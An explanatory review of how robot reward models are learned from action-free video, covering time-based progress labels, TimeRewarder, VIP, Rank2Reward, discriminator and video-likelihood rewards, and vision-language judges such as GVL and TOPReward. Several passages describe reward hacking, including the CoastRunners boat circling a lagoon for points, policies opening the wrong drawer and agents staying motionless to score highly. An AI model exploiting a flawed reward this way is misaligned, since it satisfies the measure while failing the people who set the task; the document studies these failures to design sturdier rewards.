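# Learning rewards from action-free video, and the risk of rewarding the wrong measure of progress

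## What it means to learn a reward from video

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or a game-playing program improves by trial and error. Each attempt is given a number, called the reward, and training changes the program's behaviour to increase the reward. Engineers have usually written the rule for calculating the reward by hand. Reward learning from video replaces that rule with a neural network, called the reward model, trained on recordings of the task. The reward model takes images of a new attempt and returns a score. For most such models this is a progress score, an estimate (usually from 0 to 1) of how much of the task is complete.

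Action-free recordings show what happened but not the motor commands or key presses behind it, which makes them easy to find. But a score learned from images of success can also rise when the agent is making no progress on the task, and an agent trained on the score may learn to raise it that way.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a reward. The agent picks actions from its observations using a policy, which is usually a neural network. A rollout is one attempt from start to end. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in a rollout, with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's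 *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99. An agent that collects a single reward of 1 after 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps has a return of 0.84, so discounting mildly favours speed.

The simplest reward to write down gives 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. This is called a sparse reward, and it is very hard to learn from. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that every failed attempt receives the same total, so nothing guides the search before the first success. Reaching that success can take a long time. In the video game Minecraft, chopping one log while already facing a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) estimate that a naive random policy would do this with a probability of one half to the power of 60, or about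 one in a billion billion.

A dense reward gives the agent feedback after every step, for instance for moving its hand towards a drawer handle, gripping it and pulling the drawer open each further millimetre, but someone has to design it. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) says that this often takes expert knowledge, long tuning or privileged access to the true state of the environment. A simulator stores the position of a drawer as a variable, but a robot in a real kitchen has no such variable to read. According to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the robot lacks a signal that separates actions that move the task forward from those that change nothing or undo earlier work. Progress scores learned from video are an attempt to supply that signal without designing it by hand.

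### Why video, and two ways to use it

Robot data is scarce because collecting it requires a robot, a trained operator and a prepared scene. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) estimate the public supply at roughly 20,000 hours. DROID, one well-known collection, took 50 people a year to produce and contains 350 hours. They compare this supply with HumanNet, a curated collection of one million hours of video of human activity, most of it filmed from the viewpoint of the person wearing the camera.

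McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video*, list the information a robot needs that the human footage lacks: actions, rewards, and any direct record of touch, force or depth. They also argue that robot actions generally cannot be added afterwards, because a robot's low-level commands do not match the unrestricted movements of the people on screen. For example, someone opening a drawer may hook two fingers over its edge and lean back, but a robot with a two-jawed gripper has no command for that movement.

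One response is to infer the missing actions and then imitate them. This works best where the person and the agent use the same controls. For Minecraft, Baker and colleagues paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers an action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's result. The model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy. They then used it to label the actions in about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a policy to imitate them. This policy was weak by itself, making 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After further reinforcement learning, it could make diamond tools, which takes a proficient player more than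 20 minutes.

In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) found an easier way to get actions for other games. Some players show a picture of their gamepad in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. By reading the buttons off this picture, the researchers recovered actions for 40,000 hours of play in more than 1,000 games, with about 96% accuracy on buttons.

Nothing so convenient exists for a human hand. Ma and colleagues estimate the hand's pose in each clip and translate it into the pose of a robot gripper, which yields a pseudo-action. Other researchers train latent actions, which are learned codes for whatever changed between two frames. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) notes that building these codes, or connecting them to real motors, may still require recorded robot actions. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) is more sceptical about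 action recovery in general, because the estimates are typically too inaccurate for imitating fine-grained tasks and generalise poorly beyond the training data. Ma and colleagues' results are somewhat more encouraging, since pretraining on 5,000 hours of human video with pseudo-actions led to better performance on unfamiliar tasks than pretraining on 5,000 hours of robot data. But both policies were then trained further on 1,500 real robot demonstrations, so the method still needed recorded robot actions.

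The rest of this section covers the other response, which is to give up on the actions and learn a reward. In Liu and colleagues' formulation, the reward model takes two consecutive images and returns a number for the change between them. It doesn't use actions, so the fingers in the video and the gripper in the laboratory can move quite differently, provided the model recognises an opening drawer in both cases. The agent works out its own motor commands by trying things and collecting scores.

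This approach also has drawbacks. The agent must practise, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments it did so for 200,000 steps per task in simulation, with a separate success signal added to the learned score. McCarthy and colleagues describe large-scale trial-and-error learning on physical robots as slow, costly and dangerous. The reward model also has to cope with distribution shift, since the rollouts it scores may differ from the videos it learned from in camera angle, room and kind of hand.

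A wrong action label makes an imitating policy a little worse at copying, but a reward that is too high in some situation encourages the agent to seek out that situation.

### A robot told to open the middle drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a robot arm faces a cabinet with three drawers and is told to "open the middle drawer". They ran it in a physics simulator and repeated it on a physical arm. The robot succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. The upper drawer starts partly open, which makes it a distractor. If the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open, Luo and colleagues count a wrong-object failure, meaning the right action on an object the instruction did not name.

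A rollout lasts 300 simulator steps. The reward model receives the instruction and eight images from one fixed camera, evenly spaced over the rollout. The true outcome comes from the simulator's record of joint positions and contacts, which the reward model does not receive. The images show much of what decides the outcome only partly or not at all.

| What matters for the task | What the eight images hold |
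| --- | --- |
| Which drawer moved | Visible, unless the arm blocks the view |
| How far it opened | A shift of some pixels, with no scale in millimetres |
| Whether the gripper has hold of the handle | Touching and nearly touching can look the same |
| How hard the robot pulls | Nothing |
| What happened between two images | Nothing, for about 43 steps at a time |

A single image can also fit two different moments of a task. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a robot reaches for a drawer, opens it, puts an object inside and withdraws its hand. The image of the hand near the drawer occurs twice, once four steps before the end and once a single step before it. A model given one image at a time cannot tell these moments apart and learns roughly the average, 2.5 steps. Murphy calls this perceptual aliasing and illustrates it with a picture of a door that could belong to many places in a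 maze. Giving the model several recent frames helps if they reach back far enough. Zhang and colleagues argue that progress is never a property of an image alone, because it depends on what the robot has already done and whether it has since undone it.

The first row of the table differs from the rest. The video normally shows which drawer moved, so missing visual information doesn't explain why a reward model would mistakenly give full marks for the upper drawer.

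### The boat race

A reward can go wrong even without a camera or a learned model. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of the game, and trained an agent on the score.

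The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after being hit. It turned in a wide circle, timed to knock over each target just as it reappeared. It also caught fire, hit other boats and drove the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

An example with invented numbers shows why training would lead the boat to circle. Suppose each target is worth one point, circling lets the boat hit one every ten steps without end, and the discount factor is 0.99. Circling is then worth 1 + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + …, or about 10.5 points, while a clean run past eight targets to the finish line is worth less than 8. Circling is the better policy by the only measure the agent has, so more training or a more capable agent would only make it circle more reliably. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps on the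 way to the goal, which changed which policy was optimal.

OpenAI proposed learning from human demonstrations as one remedy, because nearly all people would try to complete the course. A reward learned from videos of people racing would rely on the same fact, and might well have kept the boat from circling in the lagoon. But OpenAI also warned that a reward computed by a neural network could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal in the real world. Such flaws are harder to spot than those in a hand-written rule, because someone can read the rule and notice that it leaves out the finish line.

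### Three kinds of error

When an agent earns a high learned reward without doing the task, there are three places to look for the cause, and they are easy to confuse.

*The training label measures the wrong thing.* A reward model needs a target number for each training image, and video comes with none. The usual substitute is time, on the assumption that later frames of a successful video are closer to the goal. But if the person in the video pauses before opening a drawer, the label keeps rising while the drawer stays shut. A model that reproduces such labels perfectly has learned the wrong quantity, and testing it against more labels of the same kind will not reveal the error. The points for targets in the boat race were a similarly faulty measure.

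*The model misreads an image.* The label may be fine, but the network gives the wrong output for a particular picture. Luo and colleagues changed the instruction given to the reward model Robometer so that it named the upper drawer. Robometer still gave higher scores to rollouts that had opened the middle one. It recognised drawer-opening, but not which drawer the instruction meant. The boat race involved no misreading, because the game counted its own points correctly.

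*The policy moves towards whatever scores too high.* This is exploitation, and it depends on one of the other errors. A flaw in the score does little harm while the rollouts that trigger it are rare, but training makes high-scoring rollouts more common, whether or not they deserve their scores. The starting policy of Luo and colleagues produced wrong-object failures in 14% of its attempts before any training on a learned score, so there were already failures that training could reinforce. As the policy changes, the reward model also has to score behaviour that was scarce or absent in the videos it learned from, and its accuracy on those videos is a poor guide to how it will score the new behaviour.

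## Training a progress score from demonstration videos

Time labels assume that later frames of a successful video are nearer the goal, and Liu and colleagues give a short argument for this. Suppose an agent receives a penalty of 1 at every step until it reaches the goal, each action always has the same result, and the demonstrator takes the shortest route. Without discounting, the best possible return from any moment is then minus the number of steps left, so counting the remaining frames gives the value of that moment, even without a record of the actions. The argument also requires each image to identify the stage of the task. People filmed in kitchens hesitate, fumble and take detours, so they seldom meet these conditions, and the assumption holds only approximately for real footage.

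### Labelling one frame at a time

The simplest progress label rises evenly from 0 at the first frame of a video to 1 at the last, so frame t of T gets (t − 1)/(T − 1). For *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos*, Chang, Prakash and Gupta (2023) trained a network to predict this label from a single image. They used clips from Epic-Kitchens, a collection of first-person kitchen video, that showed people opening drawers (348 clips), cupboards (419) and fridges (261). They scored 25 recordings of a hand-held grabber tool doing the same jobs and compared the order of the scores with the order of the frames. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders agree and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.558. Painting the hand or tool out of every image raised it to 0.605, and adding a green dot to mark where the hand had been raised it slightly further, to 0.614.

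A score trained on human hands carries over to a gripper, but it puts many frames in the wrong order. Chang and colleagues also used the drawer score to train a real robot, and the version with the green dot worked best. The robot chose only one number, the distance to reach before closing its gripper, so it had few ways to find images that score too high.

### Labelling pairs of frames

TimeRewarder, the method of Liu and colleagues, labels pairs of frames instead. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, the label is

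d = (v − u)/(T − 1),

which is the share of the video's length that lies between them, with a minus sign if v comes before u.

Suppose a six-frame video shows a robot opening a drawer. The arm is at rest in frame 1, at the handle in frame 2 and gripping it in frame 3. The drawer is a third open in frame 4, two thirds open in frame 5 and fully open in frame 6. Since T is 6, neighbouring frames are 1/(T − 1) = 0.2 apart. The table gives the label for going from each row's frame to each column's frame.

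| From \ to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |

Reaching for the handle (frame 1 to frame 2) gets the same label as pulling the drawer (frame 4 to frame 5), because each takes one time step. Equal labels help early in training, when the agent has not yet touched anything and a reward based on the drawer's position would stay at zero. They also give two fifths of the total credit to movements that leave the drawer shut.

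The negative labels come from pairs in backward order, which train the model to give lost progress a score below zero. With forward pairs alone, the predictions would run from 0 to 1 and would never penalize a movement. When Liu and colleagues trained that version, success dropped sharply on two tasks, pushing a kettle with a stick and putting a ball in a basket. In both, the arm often fails to grasp the object, and the model scored failed grasps as partial progress. Adding backward pairs fixed much of this, but because they are only successful videos in reverse, they can show a drawer closing but not a gripper slipping off the handle or pulling the wrong drawer.

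The agent's reward will later come from the change between adjacent frames, so the model has to be accurate over short intervals. If two frames are picked uniformly at random from a 101-frame video, they are neighbours only 2% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore draw the interval Δ = |v − u| first, with probability proportional to 1/Δ, which raises the share of neighbours to about 19%. For the six-frame video, intervals of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of about 44%, 22%, 15%, 11% and 9%. Using uniform sampling instead reduced success on the stick task and on opening a window, both of which depend on small, precise contacts.

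Liu and colleagues divide the range from −1 to 1 into 20 bins, and the network outputs a probability for each bin rather than outputting d directly. They call the encoding "two-hot" because the training target puts all its weight on the two bins nearest the label. If each bin stands for its midpoint, a label of 0.2 puts half the weight on the bin at 0.15 and half on the bin at 0.25, and the weighted average of the two is 0.2. In the 101-frame video, the label for neighbouring frames is 0.01, a tenth of a bin's width. The target then puts 0.6 on the bin at 0.05 and 0.4 on the bin at −0.05, so the reward for a typical step depends on a small difference in weight between two bins.

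When Liu and colleagues trained the network to predict the progress score directly instead of using bins, success fell sharply on the basketball task and on lifting a ring off a peg. In both tasks, a long set-up leads to one brief, decisive movement, and the direct predictions smoothed over it. The exact number of bins made little difference.

An image encoder from CLIP, a model pretrained to match pictures with captions, processes the two frames separately. A single linear layer then maps their combined features to the 20 bins. Training adjusts both the encoder and the linear layer over 100 passes of 10,000 pairs each.

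### From predicted distances to a reward

Liu and colleagues freeze the trained model and use its predicted distance between the images before and after each step as the dense reward. If the model has learned the six-frame video perfectly, an agent that repeats the demonstration earns 0.2 five times, or 1 in total. An agent that gets the drawer a third open and then lets it slide shut with its hand still on the handle earns 0.2 three times and loses 0.2 once. With a real network, gains and losses may not cancel exactly when the agent returns to an earlier state, because the training labels encourage this but the architecture doesn't enforce it.

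With the separate success signal added, the full reward at each step is

r = predicted distance + α × success,

where success is 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. To set α, Liu and colleagues find the largest dense reward in the first 100 rollouts and multiply it by ten. In the drawer example that would make α equal to 2, so a single successful step would be worth twice as much as all the progress in the demonstration. They found that results did not depend much on the exact value.

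The success signal cannot come from the videos. The simulator supplied it in these experiments, and Liu and colleagues suggest that human annotators or a vision-language model could supply it elsewhere. The success signal limits what an agent can gain by exploiting the progress score, since an agent that collects high scores without finishing the task misses the largest reward. This limit is weaker before the first success, because until then only the learned score distinguishes one attempt from another.

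### What TimeRewarder achieved

Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten table-top tasks for a simulated robot arm, taken from the Meta-World benchmark. The tasks included opening a door, pressing a button, pulling a lever and sliding a plate. Scripted controllers produced 100 videos of each task. Liu and colleagues gave every policy 200,000 steps of practice and repeated each run with eight random seeds.

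The researchers compared TimeRewarder with three other progress rewards (VIP, Rank2Reward and PROGRESSOR, which estimates where a frame falls between a start image and a goal image) and three methods that reward resemblance to the demonstrations, including GAIfO. All six methods received the same success signal. The researchers also tested two policies that used information TimeRewarder lacked. One imitated the demonstrators' actions, and the other was trained on Meta-World's hand-written dense reward.

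TimeRewarder reached the highest success rate with the least practice on nine of the ten tasks. It also beat the hand-written reward on nine. This is surprising because the hand-written reward is computed from the true state, and researchers usually treat such a reward as an upper limit on performance. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to Meta-World's rewards giving little guidance before the arm touches anything, whereas the videos show the approach as well as the contact.

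The comparison with the resemblance methods calls for some caution because Liu and colleagues deliberately varied the starting positions of the robot and objects more than Meta-World does by default. Two of those methods align each rollout with a demonstration and work better when the rollout and demonstration start almost identically. The wider range is closer to real conditions, but it favours a method that measures progress over one that matches images.

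The learned score's own contribution to this success is harder to establish. In an additional experiment, Liu and colleagues removed the success signal and report that "no successes are achieved" in 200,000 steps, although the agent had begun to complete parts of the tasks. This remark comes directly after they introduce an extra baseline, so it may describe only that baseline. They also trained policies purely on the learned rewards for a cube-pushing task in another simulator, ManiSkill3, and report strong performance, but pushing a cube is one of the easier tasks for a robot arm. The nine wins are therefore evidence that the progress score works well alongside a separate success signal, but much weaker evidence that it can be the only reward.

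For three of the tasks, Liu and colleagues also built real-world copies and filmed people doing them, with 20 videos per task from a fixed camera and 20 from varying viewpoints. Reward models trained on 20 human videos alone or a single robot video alone led to low success in the simulator, but training on both together improved success substantially. When 100 robot videos were already available, adding the human ones left final performance about the same and made learning slightly faster. Human videos thus made up for a shortage of robot videos, but only when combined with at least one video from the robot's own surroundings. The human videos also showed the same tasks and were staged for the experiment, so they differed from video found on the internet.

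### VIP and the distance to a goal image

TimeRewarder builds on earlier attempts to get progress out of video. One of these is VIP, short for value-implicit pre-training, which Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, designed as a single reward model for many tasks. The user specifies a task by supplying a picture of the finished result. A network φ turns every image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the reward for a step is the amount by which the robot's view moves closer to the goal picture g in that representation:

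reward = ‖φ(before) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(after) − φ(g)‖.

Distances between embeddings measure progress only if training makes them do so. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues trained the network on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video of daily life, by treating each clip as a reinforcement learning problem. Every frame that is not the goal gets a reward of −1. Solving such a problem normally requires searching for the best actions, but the videos don't contain actions, so the researchers rewrote it in an equivalent form, called its dual, that uses only the values of the frames.

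Training picks a random stretch of video and treats its last frame as the goal. It pulls the embedding of the first frame towards that of the goal, and it trains neighbouring frames in between so that each frame's distance to the goal is 1 plus γ times the next frame's distance. For the six-frame drawer video, with γ set to 0.9 for illustration, this rule gives distances of 4.10, 3.44, 2.71, 1.90, 1 and 0. The rewards for the five steps are 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1. As in TimeRewarder, the number of steps determines the score, but here the steps near the goal earn more.

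Liu and colleagues later found a flaw in the training objective. In the version that the released code uses, multiplying all the distances by an ever larger factor lowers the loss without limit. They observed that successful training produced distances close to the correct ones multiplied by a constant, which preserves the order of the frames, but nothing guarantees this outcome.

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues tested VIP on 12 tasks in a simulated kitchen, each from three camera angles. A search procedure tried sequences of actions in the simulator and favoured those with high reward. With 32 candidates at each step, VIP's reward led to success about 30% of the time, and stronger search raised this to 44%, still under half. For the other pretrained networks in the comparison, stronger search often made the results worse. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the search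 had found action sequences that brought the image closer to the goal picture by those networks' measure without bringing the task closer to completion. They attribute VIP's better results to the smoothness of its distances, which leaves fewer false peaks for the search to get stuck on.

The results on a real robot arm look better. With about 20 demonstrations per task, a policy trained with VIP's reward closed a drawer in all 10 attempts and folded a towel in 9 of 10. Plain imitation with the same embedding succeeded 5 times on the drawer and twice on the towel. But this experiment used the reward only to decide which moments of the recorded demonstrations to copy most closely. The policy did not practise or search for high scores, so it had no opportunity to exploit mistakes in the reward.

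### Rank2Reward and why it needs a classifier

Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, ask less of the video. Their model learns which of two frames comes later and ignores how much later. It gives each frame i a number uᵢ, and the probability it assigns to frame i coming after frame j is

exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which researchers also use to learn from people's choices between two chatbot answers. Here the order of the frames replaces the human choice. Training raises the probability of the correct order, so u rises through the video. Because only order counts, a pause in a demonstration does less damage than it does with time labels, although the model still has to rank the frames within the pause.

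Yang and colleagues set u to zero at the start of the task and convert it into p = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), the probability that a frame is further along than the start. They argue that using log p alone as the reward would encourage exploitation, because the model has learned only from frames in successful videos. Its output for any other image is an extrapolation and may be far too high.

A simple maze illustrates the problem. It has two walls, a start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. After training on 20 demonstrations, the ranking model gave high values to parts of the maze that no demonstrator had entered, so an agent that always moved towards higher values might not reach the goal.

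Their remedy is to penalise the agent for visiting places unlike those in the demonstrations. Calculating that penalty directly would require knowing how often every possible image occurs. A classifier avoids this. It learns to tell frames of the demonstrations from frames of the agent's own rollouts, and D is the probability it gives that a frame came from a demonstration. The ratio D/(1 − D) then estimates how much more common the frame is in the demonstrations. The final reward is

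log p + α [log D − log(1 − D)],

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose, with invented numbers and α equal to 1, that a dead end in the maze has a mistaken p of 0.9 and a spot on the demonstrated route has a p of 0.6. Ranking alone would send the agent into the dead end. If D is 0.05 in the dead end and 0.5 on the route, the rewards become about −3.05 and −0.51, so the route has the higher reward. The classifier keeps learning while the policy trains, so a region with a falsely high rank may attract the agent for a while, then attract it less as the agent visits it more.

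Yang and colleagues found that their method clearly outperformed the alternatives on four of eight simulated Meta-World tasks but trailed a trajectory-matching method on two. On a real robot arm, it learned to open a drawer in 6,079 steps and to sweep every object off a table. GAIL, a discriminator-based method, never learned the drawer task and left 60% of the objects on the table. But Yang and colleagues report that their classifier is sensitive to background changes and hard to train stably against a changing policy.

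TimeRewarder has no such classifier, even though it too learns only from successful videos. Liu and colleagues rely on the backward pairs to keep its scores conservative, and they tested this by comparing the models on failed rollouts. In one, the arm made the motions of opening a window in mid-air without touching the handle. VIP and Rank2Reward mistakenly rewarded the resemblance, while TimeRewarder's score rose only when the arm had a real effect on the window. In a failed basketball attempt, where the gripper grasped the ball but never lifted it, Rank2Reward and TimeRewarder gave partial credit and VIP gave none. These are single examples that Liu and colleagues selected, so they don't show how often such differences occur.

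### Rewards for resemblance and predictability

Other methods learn from the same kind of video without estimating progress. One family uses a discriminator, a network that tells demonstrations from the agent's attempts, much like the classifier in Rank2Reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (GAIfO; Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) rewarded a policy for changes that the discriminator mistook for the demonstrator's. A recent extension, *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026), gives the reward as −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a change came from the demonstrator. Because no frame needs a time label, GAIfO suits walking or hopping, where the same pose keeps returning. In simulation, it performed as well as a policy that learned from images with the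 true reward.

An agent could exploit a discriminator by copying whatever distinguishes the demonstrations, even if it is irrelevant to the task. Torabi and colleagues report no such case, but *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) describes a related weakness. As the agent improves, its behaviour becomes harder to tell from the demonstrations, and the discriminator relies instead on details such as the colour of the gripper or the position of a spare block. The reward then carries little information about the task. The paper's standard discriminator-trained agent could lift a block but failed when two more blocks were on the table. Training can also fail completely. In *Imitation by Predicting Observations* (2021), GAIfO scored about 5 at making a simulated humanoid stand, and 856 with an extra term that stabilises the discriminator.

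*Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (Chen, Nair and Finn, 2021) trained a discriminator called DVD to judge whether two videos show the same task, using labelled human clips and some robot videos. To give the robot a new task, a person demonstrates it once on video. The robot then uses a video prediction model to predict the outcomes of many action sequences, and carries out the one whose outcome DVD rates most similar to the demonstration. On a real arm, training with human videos of six tasks as well as robot videos gave 13 and 14 successes out of 20 on two test tasks, compared with 5 to 8 with robot videos alone.

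Such a score could reward any movement that looks broadly like the right task. Chen and colleagues saw something close to this in simulation when they left out the human videos. The robot closed a drawer in 67% of trials but turned a tap in only 1%, which suggested to them that it moved to the same area whatever the request. They report no deliberate exploitation, but they used the score only to choose among sampled plans, not to train a policy. They also tested only coarse tasks.

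Video prediction models can instead supply a reward based on likelihood. In *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023) trained a model called VIPER to predict the next frame of expert videos. The agent's reward is the log-probability the model assigns to each frame the agent produces, plus a bonus for exploring. Agents trained this way often came close to expert performance across 28 simulated tasks.

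The weakness is that the most likely video may not be a typical one. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, which almost never happens. Similarly, a video of a robot standing still can be highly likely because a motionless scene is easy to predict. On their robot-arm tasks, the model gave high likelihood to motionless rollouts, and the resulting policies rarely moved. Using only every fourth frame fixed this by making the expert's movements between frames larger. Without the exploration bonus, behaviour collapsed on a set of simulated control tasks, and agents trained with another type of predictor often settled into a fixed pose that scored highly.

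In Pong, the expert never conceded a point, so the model had no examples of a scoreboard showing points for the opponent. This made the agent play erratically as soon as the opponent scored. Hiding the scoreboard made its play more stable.

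## Vision-language models as general judges of progress

Most of the reward models described so far learn a single task, so a laboratory that wants its robot to do a new job has to film the job and train a new model. A vision-language model (VLM) is a large network, pretrained on images and text, that takes pictures or video together with written text and produces text. If a VLM can estimate from a video how much of a written instruction a robot has carried out, it can score any task that someone can describe, without a new model for each one. Some researchers use a VLM unchanged, and others train it further on recordings of robots.

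### Scoring shuffled frames

Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, found that VLMs judge progress poorly when simply given the frames of a video and asked what percentage of the task is complete in each. The percentages rose steadily in almost every video, however well or badly the robot was doing. They suspect that VLMs learn this pattern from training on videos in their natural order. Rising percentages are correct for a successful demonstration, so a test on successes alone would not expose the problem.

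Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), takes 30 frames from the video and shuffles all but the first, which opens the prompt as a reference point marked 0%. The VLM then gives each shuffled frame a whole number from 0 to 100, with its earlier answers still in view, and software sorts the numbers back into the order of the video. The first frame has to stay in place because many videos also make sense backwards. A video of a drawer opening, for example, shows a drawer closing when reversed. The prompt, which *ROVER* (2025) reproduces, also states that the robot's skill is unknown and allows negative percentages for frames that show less progress than the start.

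Ma, Hejna and colleagues tested the effect of shuffling the frames on six simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, using a policy that succeeded about half the time. For each attempt they calculated the value-order correlation (VOC), which is the rank correlation between the VLM's scores and the frames' chronological order. Without shuffling, successes and failures had similar VOCs. With shuffling, the failures' VOCs spread over a wide range, because the VLM often could not work out the order of their frames. Counting every attempt with a VOC above 0.5 as a success was right 71% of the time, compared with 62% for asking the VLM whether the robot had succeeded. Guessing would be right about half the time, so 71% may be good enough for sorting recordings, but it is a weak basis for a reward.

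GVL did worse on longer and more delicate work. On 250 real two-armed tasks, such as folding a dress or removing gears from a board, the median VOC was 0.12. Adding one worked example of the same task to the prompt raised it to 0.37, and the example could be a video of a person doing the task. Ma, Hejna and colleagues also used the changes in GVL's scores to decide which moments of recorded demonstrations a policy should copy most closely. This helped on four of seven tasks but reduced success at opening a drawer from 6 in 10 attempts to 4 in 10. They attribute the loss to the overhead camera, which did not show the drawer in enough detail. They also expect difficulty with wiping and stirring, where similar images recur and the frames have no unique order.

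### Reading the probability of "True"

GVL depends on a VLM writing 30 sensible numbers in the right format. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the commercial model in the original experiments, could do this, but models that anyone can download do it badly. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) ran GVL with one of these, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 497 recordings of real robots succeeding at 113 tasks. The average VOC was 0.32. They argued that the model might understand the videos well enough but be poor at expressing its answer as a number.

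Their method therefore avoids written numbers. The prompt contains the video up to the current moment, followed by a statement that it shows a robot completing the given task, and asks whether the statement is true. A VLM chooses its next word from a list of probabilities, and TOPReward reads the probability of the word "True" directly from that list. The score at frame t is

rₜ = log P("True" | frames 1 to t, instruction).

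Suppose, for illustration, that the probability is 0.01 while the gripper approaches the drawer, 0.2 when the drawer is half open and 0.8 at the end. The scores are −4.61, −1.61 and −0.22. To draw a progress curve, Chen, Harrison and colleagues rescale the scores so that the lowest in each video becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which gives 0, 0.68 and 1. Rescaling requires the complete video. It also hides failure, since an attempt whose probabilities rise only from 0.01 to 0.03 still gets a curve from 0 to 1. The raw scores avoid this problem, and the researchers use them to compare attempts.

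With the same Qwen model and recordings, TOPReward raised the average VOC from 0.32 to 0.94. Each score comes from a separate query, so the model cannot continue a rising list, although the length of the clip might still affect its answer. To test whether the instruction mattered, Chen, Harrison and colleagues paired 150 successful videos with wrong instructions. The average raw score fell from −1.68 to −5.04, which corresponds to a drop in probability from about 19% to 0.6%. Clip length alone cannot explain the drop, because the videos were the same. But the wrong instructions came from whatever other tasks were in the collection, so the test does not isolate a case like the three-drawer cabinet, where the right and wrong instructions differ by one word.

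The wording and formatting of the prompt made a large difference. An earlier version used the probability of the whole instruction given the video as the score. Chen, Harrison and colleagues think it worked less well because it rewards the mere presence of an object. If the task is to peel an apple and an apple is in view, the word "apple" becomes likely whether or not anyone is peeling it. Wrapping the final prompt in a chat template, the standard markup for a conversation with a user, cut Qwen's VOC from 0.95 to 0.50 on three of the four sets of recordings. Google's interface for Gemini 2.5 Pro requires such a template, and with that model GVL did better than TOPReward.

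This sensitivity may help explain a large disagreement between laboratories. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested TOPReward with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on its own recordings and found a correlation of only about 0.4. It used a different formula for the correlation, but Chen, Harrison and colleagues report 0.92 with that formula as well. Each group's method performed better on that group's own recordings, so neither result settles how well TOPReward would do in a new laboratory.

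GVL and TOPReward used their scores to filter recordings or weight demonstrations, not to train a policy by trial and error. Policies therefore had little chance to exploit mistakes in the scores, as in VIP's test on a real arm. Zhang and colleagues describe the output of an untrained VLM as a "semantic prior", a general indication of how well the images fit the words, rather than a calibrated measure of progress.

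### RoboReward and the supply of failures

Training a VLM to judge progress requires examples of both failure and success, but robot datasets contain few failures. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million recordings from many laboratories, consists almost entirely of successful demonstrations because researchers gathered it to teach robots by imitation. A model trained to score only successful demonstrations could score them all correctly by giving every video full marks.

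Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOREWARD*, manufactured the missing failures from the successes. Their reward model, RoboReward, takes an instruction and a video of a whole attempt and returns a single score:

| Score | State of the scene at the end |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | No relevant change, for instance because the robot handled the wrong object |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
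| 3 | Good progress, with a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | Right except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

They chose a progress scale over a yes-or-no judgment because, in an experiment on three simulated tasks, policies learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned success signal. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale, and people can apply them more consistently.

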